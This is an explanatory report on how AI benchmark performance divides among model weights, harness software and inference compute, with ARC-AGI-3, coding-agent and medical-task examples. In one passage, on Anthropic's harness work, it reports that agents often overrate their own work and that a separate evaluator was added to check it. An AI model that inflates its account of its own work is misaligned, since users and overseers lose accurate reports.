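# Attributing AI capability to model weights, harness and inference compute

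## The three inputs to what an AI system can do

How well an AI system does a task depends on three inputs: the trained model, the software that runs the model, and the computation the system uses while it works. Attributing capability means dividing the credit for performance, or for a change in performance, among the three. People usually want to know how much is due to the model, since it is the expensive part to make and the part that companies name, sell and compare.

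ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of small turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and the score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The two setups differed only in the software between the model and the game.

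ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had already run the earlier GPT-6 Astra in both setups in September, and it describes them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface and relies on the model to record whatever it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's own developer. These keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the earlier part of a long conversation, which is called compaction.

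The reason these two features matter so much had become clear in July, when OpenAI investigated the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game almost from scratch on every move. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

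### Weights, harness and inference compute

The model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weights determine how probable each possible next token is after any sequence of tokens. Training does not determine which tokens the model receives, how many it produces, or whether its output has any effect. For example, the words "move left" do nothing in a game until a program passes them to it. In ordinary use the weights also stay the same from one request to the next, so anything the model needs from an earlier step has to be given to it again as input, which is why losing its reasoning hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance so badly.

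The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It builds the context (the tokens the model receives at each step), runs the model's tools and decides when to stop. Harnesses range from bare to elaborate. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which adds a sandbox where the model can run its own code. Astra used it to build a set of tools for each game. For a maze game with guards, it started with a route finder, then added a combat solver and a program to model the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no code interpreter.

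Inference compute is the computation a system spends while the trained model works on a task. Outsiders can seldom count it directly, so they use tokens or money as a stand-in. Many models also come with a dial for "reasoning effort", which governs how much the model reasons before it acts, and it is easy to mistake the dial for the quantity. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings of the dial in both harnesses, with these scores and costs (to the nearest thousand dollars) on its Semi-Private set of games:

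| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% for $37,000 | 98.4% for $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,000 | 98.4% for $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, going from medium to max effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by almost half, presumably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves. At the bottom of that column, however, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. The harness also affects token use. In games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens overall. So the higher scores on the right of the table did not come from more compute, and inference compute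 cannot be entirely separated from the harness that uses it.

Training compute, the total computation used to produce the weights, is a separate quantity. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Performance has risen with training compute along fairly regular curves, which Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* as a power law. Some laws also use training compute to define which models they cover. But it affects performance only through the weights.

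Capability is a function of three inputs, v(w, h, c), where v is the performance that a system with weights w, harness h and inference compute c reaches on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. For GPT-6.2 Astra, v is 70.3% with one harness and 100% with another, so a benchmark score measures the whole triple rather than the weights alone. OpenAI drew much the same lesson from its July experiment. It had an interest in doing so, because people were reading a low score for the triple as a low score for its model.

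Crediting the harness alone is just as easy a mistake to make. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's best result by 37 points. But a harness can't score anything without a model, and GPT-5.6 Sol got only 38.3% on the public games with the same two memory features switched on.

Rules that apply to models rest on the assumption, as Goemans and colleagues put it, that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it. If capability instead depends on the weights, harness and inference compute together, a regulator who has tested a model in one harness at one inference compute budget knows its capability only for that combination, and other people can change the harness or the budget without changing the weights.

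### Cases on the border between inputs

Some enhancements do not fall neatly under one letter. One is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower body of examples. It changes the weights, so this report counts it as a change in w, however small and inexpensive it is. Goemans and colleagues instead group fine-tuning for a narrow use with harnesses and tools, under the name "systems gain", because they separate standard training from anything done to the model afterwards. That division suits a regulator who wants to know what can happen to a model after its developer has tested it. It is awkward for dividing credit, because a tester can isolate the effect of the changed weights by running the original and fine-tuned models in the same harness at the same budget and comparing their scores.

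Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, is harder to classify when the attempts take place inside a harness. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, as in its products. This training produces a new w fitted to one kind of h. Some of the 37 points that the Provider Adapter "added" to GPT-6 Astra may therefore reflect ability that training had put into the weights but the Standard harness hid. The scores alone are not enough to determine which description is better. It is sensible to count the training under w and treat the fit between w and h as an interaction, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. A similar problem arises with inference compute. Longer reasoning did little for earlier models, and Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement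 learning with making it useful.

A harness can also call several models. If it runs five copies of one model on a problem and keeps the best answer, w stays the same, h changes and c rises about fivefold. If it sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, or has a second model check the work of another, then w stands for a list of weights, and "upgrading the model" is ambiguous unless we specify which one. Compaction raises the same issue, because a model has to write the summary.

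Private data and equipment can also improve what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues use "asset gain" for the improvement from things the model's developers and testers did not have, such as classified data, specialised sensors or a government's expertise in nuclear physics. Suppose an intelligence agency connects a model to its own list of undisclosed software flaws. The connection is part of h, but the list is better kept separate, because anyone can copy a harness once they know how it works, while the list stays with the few who hold it. The list should be stated as a condition of the test, so that results with and without it count as separate measurements. If the agency trains the model on the list instead, the gain becomes part of w.

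All of this assumes that w is fixed. Continual learning, in which the weights keep changing during use, would break that assumption. So far it tends to damage old skills as the model acquires new ones, and Goemans and colleagues give this as the reason current language models are largely static. If a model did learn during use, evaluators would have to record the date of the w they tested, and their results would become outdated as the weights changed.

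### Four questions about credit

"How much is due to the weights?" can mean at least four things, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores give a different answer to each.

Attributing capability may mean explaining the differences among many systems. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with a provider adapter, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%. If each pairing of model and harness counts as a system, a simple analysis of variance assigns about 88% of the variation among these four systems to the choice of harness, 8% to the choice of model, and the rest to the interaction between them. (This treats the two companies' adapters as one harness, which is only roughly true.) Replacing Argon with an imaginary weak model that scores 5% in either setup would raise the model's share to about 94%, although nothing about Astra would have changed. A variance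 share describes the set of systems being compared and can be very misleading about any one of them.

Astra with its adapter scores 50.2 points higher than Argon in the Standard harness, but how that gap divides between weights and harness depends on which changes first. If the model changes first, the new weights add 20.5 points and the harness adds 29.7. If the harness changes first, it adds 47.7 points and the weights add 2.5. Both calculations are correct. One remedy is to average each component's contribution over the possible orders, which gives its Shapley value.

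How much of a capability gain is attributed to the weights also depends on the baseline. GPT-6 Astra, working as an engineer, edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and raised its score on a 500-question mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the model had repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores between 44% and 52% with its long "thinking" mode switched off, which is the default setting. The edit therefore adds about forty points if the baseline is the unedited model with thinking on, but roughly nothing if it is the model's default setting.

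An input can strongly affect performance without contributing to its growth over time, which is the question that matters most to forecasters. In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's models go from 7.8% on July 9, 2026 to almost 100% on September 2, but the July score used the Standard harness and the September score used the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness at both dates, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for eight weeks. The rest of the increase reflects a switch to memory features that OpenAI was already using in July. If ARC Prize had used provider adapters from the start, the harness would have been just as important to every score but would have explained little or none of the increase.

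A system can do nothing if any one of its three inputs is removed entirely, because without weights there is no model, without a harness no move reaches the game, and without compute the model produces no tokens. Removing an input therefore can't show how much of a score to credit to each. It is more useful to measure what the system loses when one input is replaced with a plainer one. For GPT-6 Astra at max effort in the Provider Adapter, moving to the Standard harness lowers the score by 35.9 points, while turning reasoning off lowers it by only 1.9. In the Standard harness, however, turning reasoning off lowers the score by 27.5 points. Anyone who hopes to limit what a system can do by withholding one input, whether by keeping weights secret or by rationing compute, needs to know how much the system would lose with a plainer substitute and what the other side will still have.

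## How a harness changes what a model can do

A harness lets a model do extended work by calling it repeatedly in a loop. Small choices about how the loop runs can determine whether the model applies its abilities to the task.

### The agent loop

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures, C, U and T, that work on a state s. The state holds the history of the run, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment (for example, what a browser is showing) and the remaining budget. C builds a context from the state, and the harness samples an action a from the model's distribution of responses to that context. U carries out the action, records the result and updates the state. T determines whether to stop, and the cycle repeats while T(s) = 0. The weights are used only when the model responds, apart from extra calls such as summaries, which the paper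 counts as part of U.

Suppose a program crashes when it averages an empty list of exam marks, and a user asks an agent to fix it. The bug is invented, but the tools and rules below come from the harness built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

On the first turn, C combines the standing instructions (read a file before changing it, never claim that a test passed without running it), the tool descriptions and the user's report. This input does not yet include the program's code, so the model outputs a request to read the file that handles marks. U reads the file, adds its text to the history and subtracts one step from the budget. T continues the run because the model's output was a tool request rather than a final answer.

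On the second turn, C sends all of this again, plus the text of the file. The model can now detect that the function divides by the number of marks, which is zero for an empty list, and it outputs a request to replace the faulty line. U confirms that the model has read the file in this session, makes the change, runs a quick check for syntax errors and undefined names, and adds the findings to the history. T again lets the run continue. On later turns the model would run the program's tests and then write a closing message to the user, which ends the run.

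*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the same cycle. Each request repeats the entire previous request and adds the latest results, so the input grows with every turn. If the fixed instructions take P tokens and each turn adds k more, n turns send nP + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. With P = 1,000 and k = 500, ten turns send 32,500 tokens and a hundred turns send about 2.6 million. Codex keeps the old text unchanged at the start of each request so that the server can reuse earlier computation, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the repeated text. But eventually the history no longer fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call.

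### The main components and the failures they prevent

A model acts through the tools its harness provides. These can be a set of purpose-built tools for reading, searching and editing, or only a shell, which runs any command the model types. Fan and colleagues compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest of their four models, solved 25.2% with the full set and 10.2% with the shell alone. On another benchmark, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after it called tools that weren't available. Nemotron-3 550B did better with the shell alone (69.4% against 65.8%) at about half the cost, probably because it could combine several operations in one command. So purpose-built tools help a model that can decide what to do but can't reliably write it as a command, and they can hinder a model that can do both.

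Context management keeps the history of a long run within the model's context window. The most economical version that Fan and colleagues tested replaces long, old tool results with short placeholders once the history passes 60% of the usable window. If the history still exceeds 85%, the model summarises the oldest events. This version keeps the task description and the latest turns word for word. On SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window, 79% of runs without context management overflowed, and the managed versions solved 35.7 percentage points more tasks on average. With a 128,000-token window, 9% of unmanaged runs overflowed and the gap was 2.7 points.

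Planning helps a model that loses track of a task or gives up too early. The harness provides a tool for writing a plan and shows the current plan on every turn. Having a plan reduced the share of Nemotron-3 30B's runs that ended before it had changed any file from 69% to 28%. The two strongest models hardly needed this help. The plan cut their costs by about 30%, mostly by removing repeated checks after an edit, but their success rate fell slightly.

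Checks catch a model that is repeating itself or has wrongly declared success. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) traces a run on a bug in Django, a web framework. By turn 32 the model had repeated an earlier request without changing any source code, and on the next turn the harness prompted it to stop repeating itself and change approach. Checks can also help determine when a run stops. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the model alone determines when to finish in the widely used harnesses OpenCode and goose, whereas the Mingbird harness also runs executable checks.

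Some harnesses call another model, or the same model in a fresh context. InfoQ (2026), describing harness work at Anthropic, reports that agents often overrate their own work, especially on subjective tasks such as design. Anthropic therefore added a separate evaluator that tries out the web pages the first agent built and sends back criticism. The full design also has a planner and passes work between sessions in structured files, so no single context has to hold the whole project.

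### Switching off one component at a time

Wang and colleagues built a small harness called MH-Lab to measure what individual components contribute. They could switch off one component and keep the rest of the loop fixed. They tested two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on 107 medical tasks. The tasks involved calculating clinical scores from a database, finding a fact in a long patient history, producing files from clinical data, and handling hospital paperwork in a browser. Each model attempted every task three times in each condition. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for the full harness and the change in score when one component is removed. Bold marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

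| Model and condition | Clinical scores | Patient history | Data files | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full harness | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, no context management | +0.01 | **−0.12** | −0.04 | **−0.39** |
| Qwen, no planning | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, tools hidden behind search | 0.00 | **−0.14** | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS, full harness | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
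| GPT-OSS, no context management | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | **−0.17** |
| GPT-OSS, no planning | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | **−0.18** |
| GPT-OSS, tools hidden behind search | **−0.04** | −0.06 | −0.04 | **−0.15** |

Without context management, Qwen lost nearly all of its score on the browser tasks, and 67 of its 72 runs overflowed. Wang and colleagues deliberately made overflow likely by limiting each request to 65,536 input tokens, because existing harnesses running with the models' full windows summarised the history in only 2–5% of runs. The loss of 0.39 therefore measures the benefit of context management when space is short. The component would have made little difference to most runs with a full window.

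Removing the plan cut GPT-OSS's median browser run from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score fell almost to zero. Qwen's browser score did not change. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that recovery from errors and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness and not of the model, because a model sees only the context it receives and has no other memory. But these two models behaved very differently in the same harness without a plan, so persistence must depend partly on the weights. Removing the plan did affect Qwen on the clinical-score tasks, where the number of its runs without the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96, although its average score, already very low, fell by only 0.02.

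Some harnesses hide their tools behind a search function to save context. In MH-Lab's version, the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a special command. Qwen usually found the right tool but called it directly by name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of its 96 clinical-score runs, about 18 times per run, and tripled its token use with no gain in score. The fault lies in this interface, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, lets a model call a tool directly once it has found it.

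Making a model search for information can also hurt its performance. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer, and 82.1% in one where it could reach the bank's policy only through search.

GPT-OSS scored 0.18 on the browser tasks with the full harness, but its losses from switching off three harness components one at a time add up to 0.50. The sum exceeds the score because the model needed all three components at once, so removing any one of them eliminated most of the score. The loss from switching off a component therefore shows how much the system depends on it, but not what share of the score it contributed.

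### Swapping one complete harness for another

Most finished harnesses have some version of the important components, so switching harnesses can matter less than removing a component from one. Across five models and five existing harnesses, Wang and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its interaction with the model.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found an even sharper contrast between success and cost. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task.

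| Harness | Tasks solved, Qwen | Tasks solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and with only 50 tasks, even the largest gap is borderline statistically significant. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The number of turns explains little of this difference, since OpenCode averaged only slightly more turns than Goose. However, OpenCode averaged about two turns per task in which the model neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose, and each of those turns resent the whole history.

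The factor of 40 is probably too high, though, because Goose's count seems to leave out much of the repeated input. It works out at only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and tool descriptions that three coding harnesses send with every turn, and even the leanest used about 800 tokens before adding any history. Vats and Golev took Goose's count from a different kind of record than the other two, and they mention accounting as a possible cause of the gap. Their counts for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which came from the same kind of record, differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Using each vendor's prices, Liu and Han found that the most expensive of their harnesses cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. So a harness can change cost a great deal while hardly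 changing success.

Lewis, by contrast, found that changing the harness had a large effect on success. Both versions ran the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The plain version sent the full conversation on every turn and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. The improved version started shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window, and intervened when the model stalled. In the Django run, it eventually cut a tool result from 26,684 characters to 512, keeping the beginning and end.

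With a very small window of 20,480 tokens, the improved harness raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. With 43,008 tokens, the number rose from 76 to 87, and with 262,144 tokens, the plain harness solved 102 and the improved one 101. The plain harness therefore solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest window than with the largest, and the improved harness recovered about half of that loss. This comparison is approximate because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times and each task only once per version. The same package, without retuning, also helped three other models in the smallest window. Because the package combined several changes, including the shortening and the response to stalls, their separate effects are unknown.

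The improved harness also used much more compute. In the smallest window, turns rose from 3,280 to 6,517 and input tokens from 37.8 million to 80.7 million. Input tokens per solved task rose from about 0.9 million to 1.1 million. The improved harness raised success by letting the model keep working after the plain version would have stopped. In the notation v(w, h, c), Lewis held w fixed and changed h, which also raised c.

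The difference from Vats and Golev's result is not very surprising, because Lewis imposed a small context window and compared a harness that could handle it to one that could not. Vats and Golev compared three finished products without imposing that limit.

### Unlocking ability, adding ability and saving compute

A better harness can bring out ability the model already has, add ability through tools, or let the model do the same work with less compute. Any of these can produce the same rise in a benchmark score, but each implies something different about what the weights can do.

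Unlocking is easiest to see when a model has the answer but fails to deliver it. In a harness called ZeroClaw, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes found the right fact in a patient's history but did not save it in the required file. When Wang and colleagues switched on a check that reminded the model if the file was missing, the model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.51. GPT-OSS received the same reminder in another harness and filed four more answers, but the reminder couldn't make them correct, and all four were wrong.

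Much of the difference between harnesses on the clinical-score and patient-history tasks seems to come from whether a run ends with an answer. For the same model, the share of runs that did so differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of the ten comparisons.

Limits on response length can also hide a model's ability. Liu and Han found that OpenCode did not continue a response that reached the maximum length. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, 33 of which failed, and OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the two other harnesses. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the cut-offs caused part of the gap, though chance could also explain an increase of that size.

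Gains from unlocking may fade as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. A later model that didn't do this would benefit less from the resets.

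Tools add ability when they supply something that the weights don't contain. A database gives the model a patient's test results, and the bug-fixing agent can run the tests to find out whether its repair works, which it could not be sure of by reasoning alone. But the model still has to use what it gets. Hermes, another harness in the medical study, normally requires the model to search for its browser tools before using them. With the search switched off, GPT-OSS used the browser in all 24 tasks instead of 3, but it still completed none of them. With the same change, Qwen's score rose from 0.17 to 0.50 on a set of 12 tasks.

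It is not always clear whether a harness adds ability or unlocks ability the model already has. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a route finder for a maze game, the knowledge of how to write it came from the weights, and the sandbox only ran the code. A useful test is whether the model could have done the same step in its own reasoning, given enough tokens. If so, the tool mainly saved compute; otherwise, it added ability.

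A score that ignores cost does not show how much compute a harness saves. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts in Liu and Han's experiment and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code sends a preamble of about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every turn and also keeps the model's reasoning in the history. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, the harness with the shortest preamble used the most tokens of the three, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

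Low token use can be a sign of failure. Without context management, Qwen used only 30% as many tokens on the browser tasks because most of its runs broke down early. Cost per solved task is a better measure because it includes failed attempts. A cheaper harness can also make up for a lower success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one attempt cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, so a user with a fixed budget could make three to four times as many attempts in OpenCode. The user would then solve more tasks there, as long as further attempts kept finding new solutions.

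## How inference compute raises performance, and where it stops

With the weights w and harness h fixed, performance v(w, h, c) usually rises with inference compute c over a wide range of budgets and then levels off. Where it levels off depends on the model, the harness and the task.

### Three ways to spend inference compute

A model can reason for longer before it answers. It spends roughly the same computation on every token, about two FLOP per active parameter (a weight used in processing that token), so a model that has to give the product of two long numbers immediately can do little computation. If it writes out the partial products first, it gets more computation and can use each intermediate result in the next step. It can also notice a mistake and start again.

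A harness can also run the same model on the same task many times in parallel and keep one of the answers. The attempts don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware a hundred of them take about as long as one.

The harness can also let an agent continue for more turns, so it can test its work and recover from a failed approach. Every turn resends the history, so extra tokens add fewer turns than one might expect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a harness that summarised the history once it passed 130,000 tokens. If the history averaged half that length, a limit of 10 million tokens would allow only about 150 turns.

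### Repeated attempts and the need for a check

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02, that chance is 18% for 10 attempts, about 50% for 35, and 87% for 100.

That 87% is the chance that at least one of the hundred answers is correct. A user who picks one at random is still right only 2% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, which is unlikely when p is 0.02. So the system needs a very accurate way to check answers. If a check passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, the first answer to pass is correct with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or 67%. If it passes 10% of wrong answers instead, this falls to 17%, and making more attempts doesn't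 improve it.

Repeated attempts therefore work best on tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as writing a mathematical proof that a computer can verify or a program that has a thorough set of tests.

The formula also assumes that p is known for the specific task, but a benchmark gives only an average over many tasks. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate on the two stays at 50% however many times it tries.

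McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much parallel attempts raise scores on real benchmarks. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple harness. They compared using a whole token budget on one attempt with splitting it among ten, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it.

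| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Budget above which ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
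| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, the model works with tools over many turns, so splitting a small budget across attempts ends them before they make progress. On the other two, it only writes answers, so short attempts are nearly as good as long ones. HealthBench also shows that an average p can mislead. If the 50.1% success rate applied equally to every conversation, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 99.9% of them. The actual figure of 78.4% means that the models nearly always failed on some conversations.

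Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse when the budget was split across ten attempts than when it all went to one, although the test used only twelve problems.

The large gains on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam would be hard to obtain in practice, because someone asking a medical question has no answer key for choosing the best of ten replies. Even the single attempts in the table had some of this help, since models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and the score counted the best one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then changed it.

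Feedback during the run also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Much of the larger gain therefore came from the examiner's feedback.

### Why gains look linear on a logarithmic axis

Charts of inference compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which every tenfold increase has the same width. When p is small, 1 − (1 − p)^k is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of k. The curve stays near zero while k is much smaller than 1/p, climbs from 10% to 90% as k grows about 22-fold, then flattens near 100%.

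A benchmark's curve is the average of many such S-curves, with those for harder tasks rising further to the right. Suppose the benchmark has about as many tasks with p near 1/100 as with p near 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then makes a similar number of new tasks likely to be solved, so the average rises in a nearly straight line. The line flattens when few unsolved tasks are left, or when the model has almost no chance of solving those that remain.

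Longer runs produce a similar line, because longer tasks need more tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI compared the time skilled people need for 289 programming and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each one. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, so each increase in the token budget lets agents solve longer tasks. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is much steeper than proportional, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so the rule is best treated as a very loose guide.

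A straight line on this kind of chart means that each gain takes more compute than the last. If every doubling of the token budget adds five points, the first five points above a 1-million-token budget take another 1 million tokens, while the same gain from 32 million takes another 32 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that rerunning a model and keeping the best answer produces the same nearly straight stretch between about 20% and 80%, so the line alone is not evidence that a model is reasoning cleverly.

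Readers also can't tell from a chart whether a higher score comes from a better model or a bigger compute budget if the two models' curves don't cover any of the same budgets. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, the high-compute version scored 88% on ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, compared with 32% for the best version of its predecessor, o1. But the high-compute o3 used more than a thousand times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. Forethought argues that a steeper slope or a higher plateau would be convincing evidence of progress, because shifting the curve to the left only lowers the cost of a given score by a constant factor.

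Performance levels off at very different token budgets on different benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically allow with their own larger ones. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, and on Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9, though the gains varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%, but typical programming evaluations already allow enough tokens to capture most of that gain. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

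Models often stop producing new answers before they use up their token budget. The harness stopped a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended 92–100% of the unsuccessful runs on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and the great majority on FrontierMath. A harness that pushed the model towards different approaches might raise the plateau, so a flat curve doesn't by itself show that the weights have reached their limit.

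Newer weights mainly extend the range of tasks that a model can solve. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks, which included a set of cybersecurity tasks. They solved those tasks more reliably on five of the benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

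### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can reach the same score with a large training run and short answers, or with a smaller training run and long ones. In 2023, before reasoning models were available, Villalobos and Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated that a developer could use about a tenth of the training compute and get the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Ord (2025) gives an equivalent estimate in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute (the compute for the main, first stage of training). These gains often stop after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

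On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, the combinations that give the same score form an L with a rounded corner. The left side is almost vertical because a model with too little training can't reach the score however much inference compute it uses. The bottom is almost horizontal because even a very well-trained model needs some minimum amount of inference compute. A developer can trade one for the other only around the corner, and the exchange rate changes along the curve. Higher scores have their own L-shaped lines, further up and to the right.

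*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for these curves in benchmark results from many models, grouping the models by training compute and averaging the ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

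Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but close to the bottom of it.

A larger model also does more arithmetic for each token, so the ratio of tokens differs from the ratio of compute when models differ in size. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 estimate of the best balance between model size and training data, imply that a model with ten times the training compute should have about 3.2 times as many parameters. In that case, the smaller model uses 14.4 times as many tokens but only 4.5 times as much compute, or about 0.66 orders of magnitude more. If the two models are the same size and differ only in how much data they learned from, the compute ratio is the full 14.4. Developers tend to fall between these cases because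 they train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla laws recommend, which makes the models cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla's data therefore suggest that roughly 0.7 to 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute substitute for one order of magnitude of training compute.

Even this range is based on one score on one benchmark. The two groups of models may also differ in age and training methods, so the amount of training compute may not explain the whole gap.

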